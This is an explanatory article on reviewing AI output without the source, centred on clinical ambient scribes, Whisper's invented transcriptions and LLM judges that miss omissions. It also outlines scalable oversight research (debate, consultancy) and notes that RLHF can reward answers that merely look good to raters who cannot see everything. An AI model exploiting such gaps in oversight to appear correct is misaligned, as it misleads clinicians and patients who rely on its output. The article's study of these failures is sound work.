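# Reviewing AI output when the reviewer cannot see the source

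## What it means to review without the source

Reviewing without the source means judging an AI system's account of something that the reviewer cannot consult. For example, a pharmacist might act on a note that software drafted from a consultation in another building, or a manager might approve the summary of a meeting she missed. The *reviewer* is the person or program that must accept, correct or score the output, and the *source* is the recording, document, speaker or event that the output is meant to describe. The source is usually the best evidence of the *ground truth*, meaning the facts that determine whether the output is correct, but the two can differ. A recording can show that a patient said he was taking his pills without showing that he took them.

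In October 2024, Associated Press reporters Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that hospitals were using tools built on Whisper, OpenAI's software for turning speech into text. Whisper sometimes produced sentences that nobody had spoken, and one transcript mentioned a drug that does not exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics". More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using Nabla's Whisper-based tool, which transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Nobody could check Nabla's transcripts against the original audio, because the tool erased it for what the company's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."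 The erased audio was strictly the source rather than the ground truth, but his objection still applies.

Nabla (2024) replied two days later that it had trained its own speech recogniser, starting from Whisper and adding 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio, and that it did not paste transcripts into patient records. Its system split each drafted note into single facts, used a language model to check each one against the transcript and the patient's background information, and passed only those with "definitive proof". A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. With further training, large language models (LLMs) can answer questions and follow instructions, and they run chatbots such as ChatGPT.

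That check can catch a *fabrication*, which is content the source does not support, only if the error arose while the software was turning the transcript into a note. If the recogniser writes the name of a drug into a pause in the conversation, and the note then lists that drug, the second model finds it in the transcript and the error passes. As Nabla describes it, the check also does not look for an *omission*, which is something the source establishes and the output leaves out, because it starts from the facts in the note.

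Nabla's better argument was that clinicians review the note soon after the visit and remember what happened, so they can check it against something other than the transcript. The company also argued that storing every consultation by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, and it let clinicians opt in to storage for individual visits with the patient's consent. Nabla further claimed that users had never reported hallucination (machine fabrication) as a significant issue across 9 million encounters. This argument is weaker because users can only report the errors they notice, and most of them had no recording to check against.

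### What researchers found in Whisper's transcripts

For the main study in the Associated Press story, the researchers did have the recordings. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips of recorded interviews through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers reviewed by hand the clips where the two runs produced different text and Whisper's version was longer than a human transcript. They confirmed that Whisper had added passages nobody had spoken in 187 clips, or 1.4%. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run added an instruction about softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

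The researchers classed 38% of the faulty transcriptions as harmful because the added text introduced violence, false details about people, or false signs of authority, such as a website link. Errors appeared in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia, against 1.2% for other speakers, and were more likely in clips with a larger share of silence. The total is probably an undercount, since the filter missed any clip where both runs produced the same invented text.

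Some practitioners gave Burke and Schellmann much higher figures than the study's. One researcher had found inventions in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. Length may explain much of the difference. The study's clips averaged ten seconds, so an hour of speech would contain about five inventions if the same rate held for long recordings. The study and the news story are also not independent, because Schellmann co-wrote both and the Pulitzer Center, a journalism funder, supported both.

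By December 2023, an updated Whisper failed on only 12 of the 187 clips. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran those clips through five other companies' services, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. It no longer is. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that newer recognisers from other developers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of noise recordings that should have yielded none.

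Whisper is still widely used, with about 4.6 million downloads a month for its large-v3 version, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). In Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of plain room noise. This figure isn't comparable to the earlier 1.4%, because the problem is worst in audio with no speech. Zolkepli's retrained version reduced the rate on room noise to 2.4%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting large-v3's rate on a broader set of non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals. But a fix can also make the model miss real speech. Another retrained model in Zolkepli's comparison wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of the phrases people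 had spoken, compared with 69.8% for standard large-v3.

Zolkepli traces the fault to the part of Whisper that writes the text, which is a language model working from a numerical representation of the sound. When the sound contains little information, the model still produces plausible text, which can read as smoothly as the accurate text around it. Zolkepli writes that "nothing downstream can tell the difference", so someone reviewing only the transcript may miss the error.

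Nabla later tested its own recogniser on the 187 clips. Raison and Humeau reported in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine* that reviewers went through the outputs three times and found no inventions. The result is encouraging but narrow, because Koenecke and colleagues had selected those clips for Whisper's failures in mid-2023, and a recogniser with different weaknesses could fail on some of the other 12,953. Nabla could run the test only because a research archive had kept the audio and the human transcripts. Nabla's default settings rule out the same test on its customers' consultations.

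### Lacking the evidence and lacking the skill

Reviewers fail either because they cannot see the evidence that would settle the question (an *access gap*) or because they can see it but lack the skill or time to judge it (a *capability gap*). The two gaps call for different remedies.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that deliberately created an access gap. A model had to answer questions about an article the model could not read, with advice from models that had the full text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with a capability gap. In these, 507 people judged claims about scientific and technological developments outside their expertise, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The AI models arguing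 before them knew more than they did but had no private document to draw on.

Training, extra time or a clearer explanation can narrow a capability gap, but none of them can restore a missing recording. A senior cardiologist reading a note drafted from erased audio has the same access gap as a clerk reading it, though she will more quickly notice a dose that looks odd. Giving the clerk the full recording would close his access gap but would not improve his knowledge of cardiology.

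Kenton and colleagues treat the hidden article as an artificial handicap that stands in for the broader differences in ability they expect between people and very capable AI. Someone reviewing a note whose audio is gone really does lack the source, so experiments with hidden texts apply more directly to that reviewer's problem than to the differences in ability that motivated them.

### Four conditions of access

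A source can also be restricted but still available. Nabla's audio is not kept by default, but Commure's *Data retention policy* sets a six-year retention period for the recordings behind its clinical notes. Once a user deletes an entry there, only authorised staff can access the stored copy, for legal and audit purposes. A reviewer could still get such a recording, but would have to request it and wait.

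| Condition | Example | What the reviewer can compare the output with |
|---|---|---|
| The source is at hand | A contract summary with the contract attached | The source itself, as far as time and skill allow |
| The source can be had at a cost | Audio in Commure's restricted storage | The source, for a few selected or disputed items |
| The source was destroyed | A consultation under Nabla's default settings | What survives: the transcript, other records, the memory of those present |
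| The source was never recorded | A conversation in a corridor | Memory, other people's reports, physical traces |

The last two rows can be hard to tell apart. Baudelaire (2023), in *All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features*, explained that Nabla's software handles audio in small chunks and discards each one, so a full recording never exists in memory or on disk. Unlike an unrecorded conversation in the corridor, where every account starts from someone's memory, the visit still leaves a transcript that software made from the sound. The clinic can also choose to keep the audio of the next visit.

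### From event to summary

A summary of a conversation sits at the end of a chain:

event → recording → transcript → summary

In medicine, software that drafts a note from the audio of a consultation is called an *ambient scribe*. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a speech recogniser produces a transcript that separates the patient's words from the clinician's, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note. The language model works mainly from the transcript, so the quality of the note depends largely on the quality of the transcript.

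Errors can enter at every step. A microphone does not pick up a wince, or anything said before the clinician starts recording. The speech recogniser can get words wrong, drop them or invent them. The language model can then misread an accurate transcript or leave out something important.

*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error introduced in the transcript, between the recording and the note. A patient says that the pain has been intense for the last two hours, but because of background noise the transcript reads "two days". A note that repeats "two days" is faithful to the transcript, so even a careful reviewer who compares the two will find nothing wrong. The error makes an urgent complaint look less urgent, and a reviewer could catch it only by checking the recording or asking someone who was in the room.

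The same researchers measured how transcription errors affect the notes written from the transcripts. They took recordings of 272 simulated consultations, added noise at several levels, transcribed them with Whisper and had a language model write the notes under fixed settings. A second model graded each note against a list of facts that physicians had audited, and the researchers counted a note as unsafe if it contained an error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk. On clean audio, 13.6% of notes were unsafe. Mild, steady background noise raised the share of wrongly transcribed words by only 0.71 percentage points but doubled the share of unsafe notes to 27.2%.

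They also tried a safeguard much like Nabla's, a verifier that compared each draft with the transcript and removed whatever the transcript did not support. Under the loudest steady noise, this lowered the share of unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5%, so about five in six of them remained. Transcription errors may not explain all of these, since some notes were unsafe even on clean audio. But comparing drafts with the transcript could not have caught the ones they did cause.

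The same limit applies when someone checks the transcript against the recording. This can show that the recogniser got the words right, but it cannot show what the microphone missed or whether the patient's account was accurate. Anyone who reports that an output "passed verification" therefore needs to say what the verifier compared it with.

### Terms from AI research

Nabla's fact-checker and the grader used by Jiang and colleagues are both *LLM judges*, language models that score or check another model's output. The fact-checker had a transcript that might itself be wrong, while the grader had a reference list that physicians had corrected. LLM judges are fast and cheap, and their verdicts agree well with human preferences overall. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews earlier work on their known biases, which include favouring answers because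 of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them itself.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to train language models on people's judgments. Raters typically compare answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model on those choices to predict what raters will prefer, then train the original model to produce answers the second model rates highly. This rewards answers that look good to the raters, which is a problem when they saw only part of what the model saw or did.

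*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker or less informed overseer supervise a stronger or better informed AI. Much of the research is about how to give people accurate training signals on work they could not easily judge alone.

In *debate*, one such method, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge (a person or a weaker model) decides between them. The hope is that each side will point out the other's errors, so the judge does not have to find them unaided.

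In *consultancy*, the usual baseline for debate, a single model (the consultant) argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues describe this setup as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues observe that outside the laboratory, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. A clinician signing a drafted note often has less than that, because the software provides finished text and no consultant to question.

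## Which errors can be found without the source

A reviewer who has only an AI's output can still catch some of its errors. A note that gives a patient's temperature as 13.7°C is wrong whatever anyone said in the consultation. But if a patient recalls that her HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was about 7.7% and the note gives 7.0%, both numbers are plausible for someone with diabetes. Only the transcript or the laboratory result can show that the note is wrong. Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no sentence in the note to question.

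Both errors come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a census of three commercial ambient scribes. The table sorts some of the paper's other examples by what could expose them.

| What the note contained | What happened in the consultation | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| A thumb splint recorded as applied | The clinician suggested the splint, then chose a wrist brace instead | The note's own plan, which sometimes conflicted with it |
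| Symptoms dating from December 2025 | The patient said "last December" without giving a year | The patient's age, which contradicted the date |
| Cetirizine, an antihistamine | The clinician prescribed Cetraben, a skin moisturiser | The transcript or the prescription |
| Cancer in the patient's mother | The cancer was in the maternal grandmother | The transcript or the patient |
| Advice but no diagnosis | The clinician said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | The gap where a diagnosis normally goes |
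| A plan that did not mention work | The clinician told the patient to stay off work | The transcript, or the memory of someone who was there |

### A census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. UK clinicians had recorded 57 with actors playing the patients, another 45 were American outpatient encounters, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40. Scribe A produced notes in two formats, which brought the total to 565 notes. None of the products had access to a patient record.

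An AI model, Claude Opus 5, then went through every note twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes it looked for one known kind of failure, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, then read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each of these candidates. They were told to reject a candidate if they could defend doing so at all. A candidate counted as verified if both models kept it, or if they split and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld it. This left 618 verified errors, about one in ten of the candidates pursued.

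These findings were spread across 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure. Different passes often found the same mistake, so the number of separate mistakes is smaller than 618; the researchers' main estimate is about 265. Some of the failures might also disappear in a clinic whose software already supplies the patient's name and the visit date. Without invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

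Scribes B and C both recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had a physical-examination section describing the rash. A reviewer could catch this error without the transcript, but only if they knew the visit was a phone call.

Other errors would give a reviewer no such clue. In a consultation about chest pain, Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. That error could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack, yet an aspirin allergy is unremarkable in a note. Scribe C replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

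The census suggests that only a small minority of errors are visible in the text. The pass for self-contradictory notes produced only 26 of the 618 verified findings. The true share is somewhat higher, since findings from other passes included impossible values such as the 13.7°C temperature. But the largest groups of findings were wrong or missing medication and allergy details, invented names and sexes, and missing diagnoses. Most of the wrong or invented details would read normally to someone who had not been present.

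*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the census's companion paper, offers a better measure of what a reviewer can do with the text alone. The researchers gave an LLM judge 300 clinical texts with no source document. Physicians had labelled a single error in 156 of them, always a wrong statement in place of a right one. At a setting where the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, it caught 51.3% of the faulty ones. This is useful for a check that needs no source. However, medical knowledge could expose these errors, such as a statement that does not fit the rest of the case, whereas a reviewer can't use it to work out whether a patient said 7.0 or 7.7.

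### How the review standard changes the error rate

Two clinicians checked samples of the census's findings without knowing which candidates the panel of models had kept. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician outside the study upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates in the samples to be genuine errors. Either the panel was discarding real errors or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected error, and the samples cannot separate these explanations.

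To measure the effect of the panel's strictness, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors, using the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. The model had verified 9.3% of the candidates under the original instruction to refute whatever it defensibly could, but verified 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one verified failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

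The choice of model also mattered, though less. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone found failures in 54.8% of the same notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5. Fox and colleagues do not treat any of these figures as the true error rate. The lenient review kept every candidate that the full panel had verified and added many more, so both standards count the clearest errors but differ in how minor or arguable an error can be and still count.

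This makes published error rates difficult to compare. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in three earlier audits that relied on human reviewers, but only 23.1% in the census. Much of the gap probably comes from the panel, which verified 24.6% of the candidates from the fabrication search but only 6.1% of those from the omission search. A reviewer can settle a suspected fabrication by looking for it in the transcript. To call something an omission, the reviewer must also decide that the note should have contained it. The researchers examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected ten because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

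The results look more alike when researchers count notes instead of errors. In the census, 15.4% of notes contained a verified omission. In an earlier study, physicians who assessed their own AI-drafted notes found omissions in 18% of them. The two studies used very different methods, so the agreement could be a coincidence. A buyer who hears that a scribe has a 5% error rate should ask what instructions the reviewers had and whether the percentage refers to notes, sentences or errors.

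### Why judges with the transcript still miss omissions

The census panel assessed specific suspicions. In everyday use, an LLM judge more often gets a transcript and a note and has to say whether anything is wrong. The companion study tested how well judges do this when the error is an omission.

Fox and colleagues needed notes with exactly one known error. They could not use human clinicians' notes unchanged as the correct versions, because all 98 they audited differed from their transcripts in at least one important way. They corrected these notes using lists of facts from the transcripts, added notes from consultations they had written themselves, and built 500 pairs, each with a correct note and a copy containing one change. The copy was missing a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202.

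The researchers tested eight versions of a simple judge. The versions differed in whether the judge checked only for accuracy or also for completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. Each version's result was how often it rated the faulty note below its correct twin, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

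In practice, a judge sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. Of the versions that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be chance. Rewording the instructions, asking more often and using software to search for better prompts mostly changed how many notes the judges flagged and did little to help them pick the right ones. A judge built on a Gemini model did better, catching about 20% of omissions while wrongly flagging less than 4% of complete notes, but it too was far better at spotting added or altered content. Physicians may not share this imbalance, although they miss many errors of both kinds.

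The weakness also appears outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models original poems, number sequences and changes to software code, each with a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged an F1 score of 71.2, where 100 means naming every missing line and nothing else. When the researchers inserted extra lines instead, the three models they tested on this task scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

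Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate one part of a text to another. A missing line gives the mechanism nothing to connect to. In support, they found that adding a placeholder wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. Someone checking a note cannot use this fix, because they would have to know where the gaps were to mark them.

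Newer models do the easier parts of the test almost perfectly. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on the poems and 100 on the number sequences. On code changes it scored only 23.4 in one reimplementation of the test and 44.7 in another. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on contracts, code changes and maths problems. These models also identified deleted lines less reliably than inserted ones.

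More capable models may well close the remaining gap on this test. But comparing two nearly identical documents is much easier than checking a clinical note. A note paraphrases the conversation and rightly omits most of it, so the judge has to work out which omissions matter.

### Listing the facts first

The remedy that worked best in the companion study was asking the judge about one fact at a time instead of asking whether anything was missing. In the fuller version, a model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

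This method caught the omission in 24.6% of 293 incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of 112 complete notes. Each flag named the missing fact. The researchers also tried a single prompt that had a model list and check the facts in one response, with extra room to reason. This caught 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes, at about a tenth of the cost per note. It output only a score, so a clinician would still have to find out what was missing.

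Listing the facts helped, but judging each one separately helped more. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave each note one overall score ranked 57.0% of the pairs correctly. Adding a list of facts to its instructions raised this to 63.4%, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 78.6%. An overall score hides omissions because one missing fact among nearly 40 barely changes it.

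Both methods missed nearly all omissions when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the fuller method caught none and the single prompt caught four. These omissions are less serious, since someone who reads the whole note can still find the information. But it was nearly always under a different heading, where a clinician looking up one detail might not see it.

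Neither method's settings worked on real scribe output. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from the census. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of the notes in which the panel had found nothing wrong. After the researchers adjusted its threshold on those notes, it flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the strict panel rejected. Even so, a clinic that adopted the published threshold would have received far more flags than the original test suggested.

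A clinic that used the fuller method would also need a separate check for fabrications, because a note can contain every fact on the list and still be dangerous if it includes an invented drug.

### What a reviewer can do without the transcript

This repair is impossible without the transcript. The first step needs a list of what happened in the consultation, which could now come only from the note. Every fact on that list would already be in the note, so the check would always pass.

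Expertise would not solve this problem, because the reviewer lacks access to the source. Suppose one patient mentions a penicillin allergy and another doesn't, and the software writes the same note for both. Nobody who sees only the note can tell which consultation it describes.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this argument in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They imagine a reviewer who always judges correctly whether an item belongs on a list, but who must name each item to check it and can check only a limited number. The reviewer can expose any wrong item on the list with one check, but has to think of a missing item to find it. The reviewer can't establish that the list is complete without outside information, such as how many items it should contain. For example, a clinician who remembers changing three medicines knows that a note listing two is incomplete, even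 if she can't recall the third.

By this argument, a reviewer cannot be certain without the source, but might still guess well. To test this, Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of words that share a meaning and asked models to correct the lists. Two mid-sized models caught 71% and 86% of the words that did not belong, but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. GPT-5.1 restored 57% of the missing words, but it also proposed additions to 84% of the lists that were already complete, so its restorations are weak evidence that it could tell when a word was missing.

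Repeated review can therefore make a document more accurate without making it more complete. If each reviewer mainly deletes unsupported statements, the fabrications gradually disappear but the omissions remain. A clinic that relies on this kind of review should not assume its notes are complete because they contain few fabrications.

A checklist of expected fields, such as a diagnosis, the patient's allergies, a dose for each prescription and a plan for follow-up, helps a reviewer notice what is missing from a note. It would have caught some of the failures in the census. Scribe A left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated in 22 consultations. One of Scribe B's notes recorded a prescription but no allergy status, although the clinician had asked and the patient had answered. When a field is blank, the reviewer can ask the clinician about it, since the software may have left something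 out or the subject may never have come up.

A checklist can't catch an omission that nobody anticipated. For example, a patient might say she stopped taking her tablets because she could not afford them, and few checklists would have a field for that. It also misses omissions when a field is only partly complete, as when a patient has two allergies and the note lists one.

A completed field can also be wrong. *Beyond Omission* (2026) checked models' answers in Bengali and English against lists of the information each task required. Counting missing items did not reveal a difference between the languages, because wrong or inadequate information still counted as present. Measures that took quality into account showed that two of the three models did worse in Bengali. A reviewer without the source can judge whether an entry in a note is detailed enough, but often can't tell whether it is true.

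Required fields may encourage fabrication. The scribes in the census often filled gaps with invented details. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Software that must complete an allergy field might similarly invent an allergy. It would be safer to let it enter "not discussed" or "inaudible" and have a person follow up those entries.

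Asking a model for its general impression of completeness is a poor alternative to a checklist. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested LLM judges on whether medical chatbots had given complete answers. It measured how often each judge scored a complete answer above an incomplete one, where 0.5 is chance. The judges' results ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on one dataset and from 0.50 to 0.66 on another.

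### How much a passed check should reassure

A check is informative only if it passes good and bad notes at different rates. If it passes 90% of the notes with an omission and 90% of the complete ones, a pass doesn't change the probability of an omission. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a pass from a better check would change it.

Suppose that 15.4% of notes contain an omission, as in the census, and that a clinic uses the single prompt from the companion study, which catches 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flags 6.2% of complete notes. Out of 1,000 notes, 154 would contain an omission and 846 would not. The check would flag about 57 of the 154 and about 52 of the 846. The chance that a flagged note has an omission is therefore:

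(0.154 × 0.369) / (0.154 × 0.369 + 0.846 × 0.062) ≈ 52%

The check would pass the other 891 notes, of which about 97 (11%) would contain an omission. A flag is worth acting on, since it raises the chance of an omission from 15.4% to 52%. A pass lowers it only to 11%, which isn't enough to justify skipping a review the clinic would otherwise have done.

The best ordinary judge in the companion study does much worse. It flags 8.3% of notes that contain an omission and 6.5% of notes that don't. A flagged note then has about a 19% chance of containing an omission and a passed note about a 15% chance, almost the same as before the check. Both of these checks had the transcript, and a judge given only the note has even less information.

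The calculation is only illustrative because its rates come from different sets of notes. The 15.4% comes from real scribe output, while the detection and false-alarm rates come from notes that the researchers deliberately altered. The adjusted threshold on real notes gives similar results, about 53% for a flagged note and 12% for a passed one.

The share of notes that had omissions before the check matters more, and it depends on the review standard. If reviewers using a more lenient standard found omissions in half of all notes, and the check's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a note that passed would still have a 40% chance of containing an omission.

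## Choosing who reviews

A clinic can sometimes improve a review more by changing the reviewer than by changing the check. Suppose a drafted note says that a patient has had no chest pain, that her lungs sounded clear and that she should double her blood-pressure tablets. The patient knows whether she has had chest pain. The clinician knows what he heard through the stethoscope and what dose he intended. Someone with the recording can check what they said aloud. A pharmacist who reads the note a week later can tell only whether the dose is plausible.

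| Reviewer | What they can compare the output with | Errors they can catch | What weakens the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant, such as the clinician | Memory of the encounter, including what nobody said aloud | Invented examinations, a wrong plan, omissions they remember | Fading memory, lack of time, deference to the draft, an interest in how the record reads |
| The speaker on the recording, such as the patient | Memory, and knowledge of what they meant and of their own life | Wrong symptoms or history, answers to questions nobody asked | Limited medical knowledge, an interest in the outcome, clinics that ignore corrections |
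| A person holding the recording | The words as spoken | Misheard, missing and invented words | Lack of time, inaudible passages, mistakes by the speaker |
| A later reader | Other records and general knowledge | Contradictions and implausible values | No way to detect a plausible error |
| An LLM judge | The files someone gives it | Added or altered content, if it has the transcript | Poor detection of omissions, errors already in the transcript |

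### The recording and the signature

The clearest evidence on the value of a recording comes from dictation, which hospitals used long before ambient scribes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) covers 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made reference transcripts by replaying the audio at different speeds, then compared each version with these. The software's text had 7.4 errors per 100 words, which fell to 0.4 after the transcriptionists' corrections and 0.3 after the physicians' review.

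The transcriptionists almost certainly had the audio. Zhou and colleagues don't say so, but they describe transcriptionists marking passages that were unintelligible in the recording, which requires listening to it.

These figures may understate how much the physicians' review contributes compared with the recording, because the physicians went second. The transcriptionists started with 8,161 errors, including easy ones such as "cereal" for "serial", and left 461, which were probably harder to spot. The physicians cut those by 29%, to 328. They did better on errors that could plausibly affect a patient's care, reducing them from 41 to 21.

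The comparison also measures only whether a note matches the dictation, not whether the dictation was right. Physicians added information to 59 of the notes and deleted some from 37, and the researchers tracked these changes separately from transcription errors. Some of these changes may have fixed omissions or mistakes in the dictation that no transcriptionist could have known about.

The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a trained person with the recording can remove most of the software's mishearings. It doesn't show how well the physicians would have done if they had reviewed first or listened to the audio themselves.

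It does give reason to doubt that physicians read closely before signing. Half the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature after the transcriptionist returned them, and the average wait was over four and a half days. Sixteen signed notes still contained blanks that transcriptionists had left for the physician to fill in, and in three the missing word was clinically significant. Another note was missing the words "as needed" from an instruction to take oxycodone for pain, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored them.

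A recorded consultation is harder to review than a dictation because nobody has yet decided what belongs in the note. A transcriptionist with the audio could confirm that a patient mentioned her sister's stroke but might not know whether the note should include it.

### Memory against a finished draft

The clinician who saw the patient can make that decision, but often without a recording. Gerke and Simon (2025) warn in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* that if a clinic destroys the audio before anyone has properly checked the transcript, physicians have to rely on memory and may be unable to spot errors.

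A clinician can add information from memory that audio does not capture. *Clinician as editor* (Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues, 2024) draws on Huntington's pilot of an AI scribe in his own practice, where he noticed that it missed non-verbal communication and information from long relationships with patients.

Clinicians remember a visit best soon after it ends. In a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians rated 356 drafts from their own consultations, half of them within about four hours of the visit. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports that the physicians found invented content in 11.5% of the drafts and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. Nobody compared the drafts with recordings to see what the physicians had missed.

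The scribe's vendor also found that, across 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% among individual physicians. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) treats the unedited notes as a warning that people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

That may be happening, but the editing figures can't show it. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so leaving 15% of notes unedited could be reasonable. Heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking either. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot changed about a third of the words in a typical note, but they may have disliked the software's style. An experimenter has to know where the errors are to find out whether reviewers catch them.

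In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

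In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

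The physicians had the patients' messages in front of them, so an access gap can't explain these failures. Any of them would also be expected to know the signs of ketoacidosis. Biro and colleagues point to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine proposes, and to a loss of vigilance when most drafts are sound. Workload may also have contributed.

The experiment was small, and because all 20 physicians worked from drafts, it cannot show how many of the same mistakes they would have made when writing unaided. The result is still a serious problem for any process that treats a physician's approval as proof of accuracy. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, unlike LLM judges, which tend to miss omissions in particular.

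In real clinics, physicians seem less willing to accept drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers several live pilots and reports that few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all the drafts needed editing. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply, according to *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026).

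Clinics buy AI scribes to save time, but careful review takes time. In an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 80% of the 141 who used scribes said they spent less time on documentation, and 32% said they saw errors often or always. If a clinic judges its scribe only by the time saved, it will reward the physicians who check least.

Altschuler and colleagues expect drafts that look complete to be "hard to resist" and want clinicians trained as editors. More simply, clinicians could write down the diagnosis, any medication changes and the plan before opening the draft. They could then check the draft against these notes and not just their memory, which the draft may already have influenced.

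### What patients find in their own notes

A patient remembers the visit and knows things about her life that the clinician may have misunderstood. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three American health systems that let them read their notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about errors, 21.1% had found what they believed was a mistake, not counting misspellings. About 42% of those patients considered the mistake serious.

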